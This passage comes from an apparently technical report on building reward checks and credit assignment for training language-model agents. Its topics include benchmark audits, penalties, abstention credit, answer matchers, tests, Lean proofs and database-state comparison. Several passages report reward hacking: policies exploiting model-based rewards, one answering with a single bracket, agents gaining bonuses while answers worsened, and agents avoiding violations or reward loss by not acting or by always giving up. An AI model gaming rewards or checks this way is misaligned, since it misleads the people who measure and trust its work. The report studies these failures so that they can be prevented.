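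The extra tests in the last row addressed the opposite error, where wrong patches pass. About a quarter of the distinct patches that passed the audited tasks' tests were wrong, and the extra tests caught a quarter of those. Adding them made no detectable difference to the scores, but wrong patches also pass the benchmarks' own tests, so the scores could not show whether the model had stopped writing them.

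The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use, which is little compared with the computing cost of training on a task. A single reading by one of the models, without running anything, matched the final verdict on more than 90% of tasks.

### How people reviewed SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues relied more on people. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the 731 tasks of the original benchmark. The stages overlap, so their counts do not add up to the total:

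| Stage | What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Repairs to container images with leaked test files or non-standard instructions | 40 |
| Round 2 | An automated audit flagged tasks, and engineers revised them | 387 |
| Round 3 | Two more audits flagged tasks, and engineers ruled on every flag | 200 |
| Final review | Edits to instructions, grading files and one test | 340 |
| Release | 391 tasks with repairs of their own and 251 without | 642 |

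Of the 200 tasks flagged in round 3, 68 were edited, 43 were left unchanged, and 89 were removed from the benchmark. One of that round's audits compared instructions with tests and reference solutions. The other ran four agent set-ups on every task and had a model judge whether the agent or the task caused each failure. This second audit found 39 tasks that appeared faulty but that the comparison had missed, since some faults show up only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

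The engineers followed a rule that also suits training tasks. If a hidden test checks a behaviour, the instruction must state that behaviour, but not how the reference solution implements it. To validate a repair in round 3, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the edited instruction alone. The engineers accepted the edit only if that solution passed.

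The team discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests and repaired one, but it generally did not write new tests. Each of the 642 tasks is solved by at least one frontier system, which shows that a solution can pass. This doesn't establish that every wrong solution fails, so the release is better evidence for the first half of the validity standard than for the second.

### Penalties and gates

Rules of conduct also need a place in the reward. One option is to subtract a penalty:

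r = u − λv

where u is 1 for success and 0 for failure, v is the number of violations, and λ is the penalty for each. Another is a gate, which cancels the whole reward if the agent breaks a rule.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time by breaking a rule once, and 50% of the time without breaking it. Its average reward is then:

| Reward scheme | Breaking the rule | Keeping the rule |
|---|---|---|
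| No penalty | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Gate | 0 | 0.50 |

With any penalty below 0.4, breaking the rule still increases the expected reward. In general, the penalty has to exceed the gain in success from the violation, which differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. A designer who doesn't know the gain can set the penalty above 1, since the gain can't be larger than that. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a weighted sum can preserve a veto if nothing else in the sum can make up for the failed requirement. The paper recommends using weights to choose among acceptable options, and separate conditions for requirements that must always hold.

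A gate penalises two violations no more than one, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) observes. The paper favours choosing the actions with the fewest expected violations and then maximising reward among them. A gate can also leave the agent with no reward to learn from. If the agent in the example keeps the rule in 5% of its attempts, only 2.5% of attempts earn any reward, and about 82% of groups of eight attempts earn none.

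*What Broke & Why* (2026) warns of the same problem with a gate that works in the opposite direction. An agent that received bonuses for good working habits had learned to raise its reward while its answers got worse. Giving the bonuses only when the answer earned credit for correctness stopped this. But on tasks where the correctness score is almost always zero, the agent would almost never receive the bonuses, so *What Broke & Why* recommends starting with worked examples, partial credit or easier tasks.

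For qualities that come in degrees, such as brevity, a designer can multiply the task reward by a conduct score. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes this as a gate when rewards are pass/fail and a softer gate when they are graded. In that paper's tests, multiplication made responses shorter without lowering the task reward, while hard gates at various thresholds made them too short.

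Penalties can work well when breaking the rule brings little advantage. Li and Shi trained a small model on command-line tasks and penalised destructive commands, such as deleting whole directories. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, with no clear change in the success rate of only about 10%. When they trained on penalties alone, without rewarding success, the success rate fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing avoids every penalty. They advise penalising specific bad actions and never a lack of progress. They also pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action, such as making a required check, and give the model a few compliant examples at the start.

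Yu's results suggest that withholding reward from attempts with violations can do little to teach an agent to avoid them. Yu trained a model on AgentDojo, a test in which text planted in tool results tries to redirect the agent. Before training, 37.2% of attempts contained violations. Training only on successful attempts without violations lowered this to 28.8%, slightly below the 30.8% from training on all successes. Using attempts with violations as negative examples lowered it to 10.3%. Overall success held up, but on travel tasks that required the agent to change something, success fell from 64.3% to zero in the one run reported by task type. Average success can therefore stay steady even when an agent has learned to avoid violations on some tasks by not acting.

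### Credit for admitting failure

If only success earns reward, an agent that cannot do a task loses nothing by guessing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) therefore gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, with c between 0 and 1. The schemes are equivalent, because adding λ to every reward in the first and dividing by 1 + λ produces the second, with c = λ/(1 + λ). Under both, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above c.

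Early in training, the chance of success is low even on tasks the agent could still learn. Suppose the reward for giving up is c = 0.4, and in eight attempts the agent succeeds once, gives up four times and makes an error three times. The average reward is (1 + 4 × 0.4)/8 = 0.325, so giving up earns more than average and becomes more likely. As the agent gives up more often, it produces fewer successes to learn from. Once it gives up on every attempt, all rewards are equal and the updates stop.

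Arora and colleagues saw this happen in a maze where the agent could either reach a goal or retreat to a safe square. At c = 0.4, agents trained with GRPO or a related method retreated every time within a few updates. Training with the related method also collapsed for a small language model that could abstain on mathematics problems, and in Minesweeper at c = 0.5. Tuning c by hand was fragile. In the maze, the agent stopped using the fallback at 0.1, kept some successes but soon stopped improving at 0.2, and collapsed at every tested value from 0.3 upwards.

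Their remedy maximises (1 − c) log p(success) + c log(1 − p(error)). Because a logarithm falls steeply near zero, a rare success has a large effect on the update. In the eight-attempt example, the method divides 0.6 among the successes and 0.4 among the attempts that avoided an error. The success gets 0.68 and each attempt that gave up gets 0.08. Giving up is now slightly discouraged, because 0.08 is below the average of 0.125. If no attempt succeeds, giving up still gets more than an error.

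On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% but lowered success by 3.1 points. In Minesweeper, a setting of 0.5 raised success from 67.4% to 77.4%. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses the same problem for search agents by varying the credit for declining. The model gets less credit for declining a question it is more likely to answer correctly, and the credit also adjusts when the model declines too often.

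These schemes reward giving up whether or not the task was impossible. A designer who knows which tasks are impossible can do better by giving full reward for reporting that an impossible task can't be done, and none for saying the same of a solvable task. Designers can create impossible tasks by removing a necessary file or permission from solvable ones. Anthropic has added a similar case to its pre-release tests, a misconfigured hacking exercise with no solution within the permitted scope.

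Developers can also reward honesty separately, although a policy can learn to game that reward too. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to follow its answer with a "confession" of any shortcuts or broken instructions, and scored the confession only for honesty. *OpenAI prompts AI models to 'confess' when they cheat* quotes the company as saying that if the model admits to hacking a test, "that admission increases its reward rather than decreasing it".

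Giving credit for honest failure cannot fix a task that is impossible because its hidden check contains a mistake. The forum post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes a set of expert-written problems in which Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions. In training, an agent would have had to cheat to earn the reward on those problems. In another *moto* task from the SWE-Gym audit, the test also required a change to a second function that the issue didn't mention. Of 40 attempts, 30 made the change described in the issue and earned nothing, and the agent had no failure to report because, as far as it could tell, it had finished the work.

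## Building checks for answers, code and changes of state

Once the specification is settled, someone has to write a program that decides whether an attempt meets it. What the program can examine depends on the result the agent produces, which may be an answer to a mathematics problem, a patch for a bug, a formal proof of a theorem or a database changed at a customer's request. The checks for these results work differently and tend to make different mistakes.

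### Matching an answer

An answer matcher works in three stages. Extraction finds the final answer in the response, usually inside a box or a pair of tags that the prompt asked for. Normalisation removes differences that don't affect meaning, such as extra spaces or different typesetting commands for the same fraction. An equivalence test then compares the result with the reference answer as strings, as numbers within a tolerance, or as formulas, in which case an algebra program checks whether their difference simplifies to zero.

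Choices at each stage affect the reward. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) recommends extracting the answer that appears after the reasoning, to exclude guesses the model made along the way. It also warns that parsing can alter the reference answer, so that a correct response may no longer match it.

To measure how much such choices matter, Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. A matcher that rejects such a rewrite has made a provable error, so nobody has to judge the case. Xin scored four matchers, each on the forms of answer it is meant to handle:

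| Matcher | Rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got any verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser descended from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 100% |
| Exact string, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (a typesetting language) | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

The last two rows are settings of the same library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. Under the LaTeX setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. For example, this setting accepted one half written as a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The matcher in the second row never rejected a correct rewrite, but it crashed on or failed to parse 12.7% of them. A training program may hide the difference between a crash and a rejection, since it can assign 0 when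 the verifier fails, as He and colleagues do. The designer still needs to log crashes separately, because fixing a parser differs from loosening a rule.

These percentages are useful for comparing matchers but don't predict error rates in training, because real responses don't contain all the rewrites equally often. Xin also invented 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare forms. On the answers from existing datasets, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

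One matcher also accepted wrong answers. Its number test allowed a relative error of 0.0001, so it rejected off-by-one answers when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted them when it was 10,000 or more. For example, it accepted 10,001 for a reference of 10,000, because the relative error is 1/10,000 = 0.0001. This tolerance suits a measured length, but a count, such as the number of ways to seat eight guests, needs an exact comparison.

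Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested matchers on models' answers to problems from four mathematics datasets in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. GPT-4o labelled each answer as right or wrong, and two people who checked 1,000 of its labels agreed with nearly all of them. Three common matchers had a precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) of at least 0.99. Their recall (the share of correct answers that are accepted) averaged 0.86, 0.92 and 0.93. On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

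In one rejected case, the model answered 45° and the reference was π/4. In another, the model wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 and the reference used the equivalent symbol for choosing four items out of n. Recall was lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers have more complicated forms. A matcher that works well for one generation of models can therefore become a worse source of reward for the next.

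In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based matcher had rejected. According to two language models, 38.5% were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these cases found one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were differences in wording, formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. The matcher's recall could still be high, because recall is the share of correct answers it accepts, whereas 38.5% is a share of its rejections. Suppose a matcher with a recall of 0.93 grades 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time. It rejects 63 correct answers and about 100 wrong ones, so 39% of its rejections are errors. This share grows as the model improves, even if the matcher stays the same.

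Matching also assumes one right answer. A puzzle with several solutions needs a check against its own rules. For a Sudoku, a program can confirm, without storing a solution, that the grid keeps the given digits and that every row, column and box contains each digit once. In work by He and colleagues, a model screened generated puzzle environments for checks that work without a reference answer, or that use computation to find what the policy must work out by reasoning. Training on these environments improved the starting model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, by 14% in relative terms, compared with 4% for training on solutions written by a language model.

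### Rules first, then a model

A language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, so it could do the matching by itself. But DeepSeek-AI kept to rules for reasoning tasks after seeing policies hack model-based rewards, and *DeepSeek-R1* adds that these rewards become easier to exploit as training progresses. A model that can be fooled rewards bad attempts, which is worse than withholding reward from some good ones, as an overly strict rule does. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek-AI could add model-based rewards in the last stage only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

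A hybrid verifier applies the rules first and asks a model only about the answers they reject. If the rules accept a share r of the correct answers, and the model recovers a share m of the correct answers that the rules missed, then

recall = r + (1 − r)m

In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, r was 0.935 and m was 0.50, which gives 0.9675, close to the measured 0.968. False positives add up in the same way, because the model can accept wrong answers that the rules rejected. In that test, precision fell from 0.995 to 0.986, so the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones rose from 0.5% to 1.4%. A hybrid also can't correct the rules' own false positives, such as accepting 10,001 for 10,000, because the model checks only the answers that the rules reject.

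This trade was worthwhile for training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the hybrid reward averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer. The choice of verifier model matters, though. When Huang and colleagues used a verifier they had fine-tuned for the job, the policy eventually earned reward by answering with a single bracket.

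TinyV follows the same design but uses fewer resources. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers that a matcher might reject. The model reads the question, the reference and the response, then outputs only "True" or "False", which adds about 6% to the resources needed for training. On 250 problems whose answers are hard to match, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with TinyV scored 68.7%, compared with 58.6% for one trained with rules alone. On three ordinary benchmarks, the two policies differed by only about one point, and the rules-only policy did better on one of the three. A model verifier adds little when answers are whole numbers, but *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise reports that a strong one becomes important when answers are harder to verify.

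### Running the code

To check a patch, the verifier applies the agent's changes to a clean copy of the repository, runs a chosen set of tests and reads the results. The set usually includes tests that failed before the fix and must now pass, and tests that passed before and must still pass. The designer also has to set a time limit and exclude tests whose results vary between runs. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified three times each, and the verdicts on two of them changed between runs.

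Tests run a program on a limited number of inputs. If a program is wrong on 5% of inputs, 20 tests with randomly chosen inputs will all miss the fault with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%. Good test writers do better than chance by choosing inputs that are likely to expose faults, such as empty lists and boundary values, but they can't anticipate every mistake.

Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of what tests miss. For HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using 80 times as many tests lowered models' measured pass rates. The largest drop was 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts counted. On MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected. But on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong, so the extended tests also had errors.

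Larger tasks have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues examined DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with tests written by hand to accept any implementation that works. They took each reference patch, removed one block of changes at a time and ran the tests on what remained. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches got full marks. Zhang and colleagues still rated DeepSWE's verifiers the strongest they examined.

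Matchers tend to reject correct answers, while tests tend to accept wrong programs. An answer that matches the reference is almost certainly right, since few wrong answers coincide with it, but a right answer can take many forms and the matcher accepts only some of them. A test suite passes any correct program, however it is written, provided that the tests check only required behaviour. But it also passes a wrong program that behaves correctly on every tested input.

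The tendency disappears when those conditions fail. Most of the SWE-Gym tasks described earlier had tests that rejected correct work because they checked details that the issue didn't mention. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a language model wrote extra tests to catch wrong patches, and 61.9% of those tests rejected even the reference patch. They conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong work or reject correct work depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a matcher or a test suite. A designer who adds tests to catch wrong programs should therefore also run them on several correct programs.

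### Checking a proof

Unlike a set of tests, a proof checker covers every case. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics formally, the task is a formal statement that the agent must prove. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. This gives a reliable reward for proving the statement, but the kernel can't check whether the statement expresses the problem its author had in mind.

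The translation can introduce errors that are easy to miss. For Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, because there are no negative values. The statement "(a − b) + b = a" is true in ordinary arithmetic, but for Lean's natural numbers it fails when a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side is 3, so an agent asked to prove it for all natural numbers can't succeed. Division can cause similar errors, since Lean defines 2/0 as 0.

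A formal statement can also be too easy to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem about repeating sequences in which N was supposed to be the smallest period. The formal version assumed that no number smaller than N was a period, including zero, but every sequence trivially repeats after zero steps. The assumptions were therefore contradictory, and since anything follows from a contradiction, an agent could prove the theorem without doing the mathematics. In another problem, the formal statement kept an inequality but left out the second half of the question, which asked when the two sides are equal.

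Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with machine-checked evidence of a fault. These counts don't give an error rate, because several versions are copies of the same benchmark. Half of the 398 concerned axioms in one benchmark. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so an agent that finds a useful one in the file can cite it instead of working out a proof.

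To see how such faults affect scores, they corrected 20 unprovable problems. Of two proving models that had solved none of the originals, one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores. Pass rates fell when Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested provers on a corrected version of the ProofNet benchmark. In training, impossible statements waste computation, and weak ones reward proofs of something other than the intended claim, as the farm-area specification did.

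Several precautions take little effort. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend banning axioms from problem files and recording the version of Lean. They also warn about `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, because it lets other proofs cite the unproved statement as fact. Another keyword, `proof_wanted`, declares the statement without making it available to other proofs. Finding differences in meaning is harder. On 92 problems chosen because they had labelled errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. A model can therefore narrow the search, but someone who understands the mathematics has to make the final decision.

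### One refund, five attempts

For office work and customer service, the verifier can compare the state of the world before and after the attempt. Take the earlier request to refund a broken kettle, and suppose the customer has three orders:

- order 501, a kettle for $40, delivered
- order 502, a toaster for $30, delivered
- order 503, a lamp for $25, not yet shipped

The account has no refunds. The task's author performs a reference run, which refunds $40 for order 501, changes the order's status to "refunded" and enters the reason "broken kettle" on the support ticket.

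The simplest check looks for a refund on the customer's account. A stricter one requires the final database to match the reference run's exactly. A third compares the database before and after the attempt against a list of required changes and a list of allowed ones. The required changes are exactly one new $40 refund for order 501, a status of "refunded" for that order, and a reason on the ticket. The allowed changes are the wording of the reason and automatic fields such as timestamps. The attempt fails if anything else changes.

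Five attempts at the task then get these verdicts:

| Attempt | What changed | A refund exists | Exact match | Required and allowed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $40 for the kettle, with the reason "arrived cracked" | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| No action | Nothing | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Wrong order | $30 for the toaster | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Double refund | $40 for the kettle, twice | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
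| Refund plus cancellation | $40 for the kettle, and the lamp order cancelled | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

If these five attempts formed a GRPO group, the first check would give each accepted attempt an advantage of +0.5, so training would reinforce the double refund as strongly as the correct one. Under the exact match, all five rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. The third check would give the correct attempt an advantage of +2.0 and the others −0.5 each.

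The exact match fails here only because the agent described the damage in its own words. A different timestamp would also make it fail. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, makes state comparison workable by designing each task so that the company's policy and the user's wishes permit only one final database. Designing each task this way takes slow, careful work, but it makes the check fast and objective.

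In the version with two lists, the check rejects every correct run if the designer forgets to allow a field that the software updates automatically. Anything on the allowed list also goes unchecked, so the agent could enter "asdf" as the reason for the refund. The database may not record whether the agent verified the customer's identity before paying, or what it told the customer afterwards. Those requirements need a separate check on the messages and tool calls.

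Verifiers in existing environments can easily miss a double refund too. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tests for such cases in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, and WorkArena, where agents work through web pages. The method replays a correct run with one planted side effect, such as a repeated write, and reads the result with separate queries before calling the official verifier. Some repeated calls do no damage. For example, setting an order's status to "refunded" a second time changes nothing, while sending a payment twice costs $40. In 33 AppWorld runs that the verifier accepted, the repeated call hadn't increased the number of recorded writes, so the study left those cases unconfirmed.

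Comparing files byte by byte fails for the same reasons as an exact match. For example, two spreadsheets can hold the same data with the rows in a different order. A better check reads the file and compares its contents. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that a verifier of output files, audited on 1,200 cases, accepted three invalid files and rejected six valid ones. All six rejections involved surfaces with the same shape as the reference but divided into different polygons. For web pages, the underlying record is usually better evidence than the text on the screen, since a page can display a confirmation even if the system failed to save the change.

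### Testing the checks, and generating them

The five refund attempts also test the checks, and the same approach works on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues derive four kinds of candidate from a task's reference solution. The verifier must accept the reference itself and an equivalent, such as the reference with an extra harmless lookup. It must reject a run that does nothing and a near-miss, made by leaving out a step or changing one value slightly. They execute every candidate, because reading a verifier's code doesn't reliably show what it will accept.

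On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 57 of the 146 airline and banking tasks tested had verifiers that failed to separate right solutions from wrong ones. On 33 of the 57, the verifier rejected the empty run, in which the agent does nothing, but accepted at least one near-miss. These verifiers rejected an average of only 53% of a task's near-misses. On the other 24, the correct course was to leave the database unchanged, so the empty run passed the database comparison. On 23 of those, nothing else counted towards the score, so the empty run got full marks. None of the 146 verifiers rejected an equivalent solution.

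In the refund task, once the return period has ended, the database looks the same whether the agent explains the refusal or never replies. Any task where the agent should refuse therefore needs a check on what it told the customer.

Zhang and colleagues found similar leniency in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. Its verifiers accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one on 27 of 82 tasks, and most of the suspected faults were errors of leniency. One task was to assign transactions to customers, but its verifier compared only five totals, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, they confirmed faults in only 6 of 33 tasks. That is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because the wrong results used to test these verifiers came from generic damage to output files and didn't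 target each task's requirements.

Writing a verifier by hand for every task is slow, so Zhang and colleagues also built Veritas, a system that has a coding agent write one. The agent receives the task and the starting state of the environment, but no reference solution and no attempts to judge. Asked simply to write a test, coding agents tend to check things that the verifier won't be able to see, or to overlook requirements that the task leaves unstated. Veritas addresses this with three additions:

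- A list of the evidence that the verifier will receive, with the rule that a recorded change of state outweighs anything in the conversation.
- A searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, banking and airlines.
- Nine principles for writing checks, for example that a correct result must pass even if its form is unexpected, and that an attempt which only reports success must fail.

When the agent has finished, Veritas runs the new verifier once. If the verifier crashes or accepts a result known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it.

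One banking task illustrates the rule about evidence. The agent had to verify a customer's identity and record the verification. In one of the attempts used to test the verifiers, the customer gave a date of birth in the conversation, but the database contained no such record. A verifier written by the same coding agent without the additions accepted the conversation as proof. The Veritas verifier checked the database for the record and rejected the attempt, as the official verifier did.

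Zhang and colleagues scored the generated verifiers by comparing the verifiers' verdicts with official ones, using only tasks whose official verifiers had passed the candidate tests. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and counted a missing verdict as an error. When all systems used the same language model, Veritas scored higher than seven general-purpose agent systems on all four benchmarks that run code or compare states. On τ²-bench it scored 0.79, while the best of the seven scored 0.73 and the worst 0.16.

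The lead over the best rival is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration once, and two runs of that rival in a separate check differed by 0.08. With a different language model, OpenAI's own agent did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks where they could compare the two. Removing the writing principles had a clearer effect. The τ²-bench score fell from 0.79 to 0.25, below the 0.56 that the same coding agent scored with no additions. Without the principles, the agent used the extra information to write more requirements, which rejected correct attempts.

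Even with the principles, generated verifiers were mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. An airline task shows how a verifier can be too strict. The customer wanted to use her free baggage allowance. Without the additions, the coding agent Claude Code wrote a verifier that required zero bags. The airline's policy gave her one free bag, so the verifier rejected a correct booking. With the rule library, Claude Code found that the allowance depends on membership, and its new verifier accepted the booking.

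Before training begins, running official and generated verifiers on the same candidates shows where the generated ones are too lenient or too strict. Zhang and colleagues have not yet used the generated verifiers to improve an agent, so it is unknown whether closer agreement with official verdicts leads to better results.

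## Giving credit in tasks with many steps

A verifier that runs tests or compares databases usually does so once, after the agent finishes. On a long task, the policy may succeed so rarely that it receives almost no reward.

### Why one reward at the end teaches so little

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, one wrong step ruins the attempt, and the agent gets each step right with the same probability. Its chance of success is that probability to the 20th power:

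| Reliability per step | Attempts that succeed | Attempts per success | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 3 | 3% |
| 90% | 12% | 8 | 35% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 87 | 91% |
| 70% | 0.08% | about 1,250 | over 99% |

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, so an agent that gets seven steps in ten right has almost no way to improve. Real agents can often notice and repair a mistake, which makes these figures too pessimistic for many tasks. But the problem does occur in practice. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model received no reward at all on 82.9% of a hard set of mathematics problems before training, and still received none on 78.2% after one pass through the data.

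GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so even a success doesn't show which actions caused it. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time and carries on after mistakes, its average failed attempt still contains 17.7 right steps, and the update makes all of them less likely. Right steps also appear in successful attempts, so over enough attempts the update makes them more likely, but longer tasks need more attempts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this *credit assignment* problem, cites a coding set-up in which an attempt averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. It also cites experiments in which agents given only a final reward settled into repeating the same safe actions.

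### Easier tasks and checkpoints

The simplest remedy is to keep the reward unchanged and start training on easier tasks. An agent that gets each step right 70% of the time completes 17% of five-step tasks, and only 23% of its groups of eight attempts contain no success. If practice raises its per-step reliability to 90%, it can then move on to the 20-step task, which it will complete 12% of the time. This approach gives the policy no new reward to exploit, but it works only if skill on short tasks carries over to long ones.

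A designer can also keep the long task but reward the agent for reaching checkpoints. With a checkpoint after every fifth step, the agent with 70% reliability reaches the first one in 17% of attempts, so the share of groups that provide no learning signal falls from over 99% to about 23%. For the kettle refund, a program could search the database for a record of the identity check and then for the $40 refund.

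Good checkpoints are hard to find for many agent tasks. Zhang points out that nobody can tell whether a search query was good until the results come back. A checkpoint should also be a state that every correct route passes through, or the reward will penalise good alternatives. *OS-Themis* (2026) scores agents that operate a computer screen. For each milestone, one model records the step to check, the expected change of state and why the task needs it. A second model then checks whether the change happened. But models can get milestones badly wrong. The quality scale in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) has a grade for milestones that misdirect the agent, such as clicking "Delete" when the goal is to save.

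Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, trained an agent at Google DeepMind with milestones that a model both wrote and checked. They had found that 42% to 49% of web agents' failures came from getting stuck partway, often in a loop. Their method, MiRA, has Gemini 2.5 Pro split each task into subgoals and mark when successful attempts reached them. Between two subgoals the progress label rises in a straight line, so with three subgoals, a step halfway between the first and the second gets 0.5. A separate network P learns to predict this label from the history of the attempt, and the reward for a step becomes

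r′ = r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where r is the ordinary reward, s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and α sets the strength of the extra reward. This looks like potential-based shaping, but it leaves out the discount factor, and MiRA trains its estimate of final success separately. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that the extra reward can change which policy is best. Larger values of α lowered the success rate.

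MiRA was tested by training Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, and running it on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on five kinds of website. The model solved 30.9% of the tasks after imitation training. WebRL, an earlier method with a curriculum but no milestone rewards, raised this to 35.1%, and MiRA to 43.0%. On the full set of 812 tasks, WebRL reached 24.0% and MiRA 30.4%. The gains were largest on GitLab and shop administration, where the order of steps matters most, and maps showed no gain. With a smaller Llama model, MiRA's lead was only 41.2% to 38.8%, which could be chance.

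MiRA also chose new training tasks to resemble the ones the agent had failed, but without the progress network, success levelled off at about 35%. The subgoals helped even though they matched success only roughly. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded, and only 60% of successful attempts had completed them all.

### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, obtain credit for single steps without any checkpoints. Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as one page of search results. Their method, GiGPO, collects all the actions that the group took in that state and compares what followed. For an action at step t, it computes the discounted return

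Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

and subtracts the average return of all the actions taken in that state. The result, which GiGPO can also divide by the standard deviation, is the step advantage. GiGPO adds it to the usual advantage for the whole attempt:

A = A(attempt) + ωA(step)

with the weight ω set to 1.

An agent might get a reward of 1 for buying the right product, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per step. In one attempt, it clicks a wrong item in the search results, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. The wrong click came three steps before the purchase, so its return is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The right click came one step before, so its return is 0.9. In another attempt, the agent clicks "next page" on the same results and never finds the product, so the return is 0. The average of the three returns is 0.54, which makes the step advantages +0.36 for the right item, +0.19 for the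 wrong item and −0.54 for the next page. GRPO would have given both clicks in the first attempt the same credit. The wrong click still gets a positive advantage here because the agent recovered from it and the only other alternative was worse.

Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text, and on WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy one of 1.1 million products. *GAGPO* (2026) gives the limits for an attempt as 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs, for the version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

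| Model | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| 1.5B | GiGPO | 86.1% | 67.4% |
| 7B | PPO | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| 7B | GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| 7B | GiGPO | 90.2% | 75.2% |

The comparison needs no extra attempts and added about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced the gain with the smaller model on ALFWorld, where GRPO scored 75.8% and GiGPO scored 85.5%. Two later methods reached 87.8% and 90.1%.

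GiGPO depends on states that repeat, as more than 65% of them did in ALFWorld. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later method of the same kind, matches states by exact text in its main experiments, so a clock on a web page would prevent a match. If no states match, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. False matches are also possible, since two identical pages can belong to sessions with different items in the basket. GiGPO can't help when the final reward is the only one and every attempt fails, because every return is then zero.

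### Estimating what a step is worth

A more direct way to value a step is to run the policy many times from the state before it and from the state after it. If K continuations from state s earn rewards R₁ to R_K, the estimated value of the state is

V(s) ≈ (R₁ + … + R_K)/K

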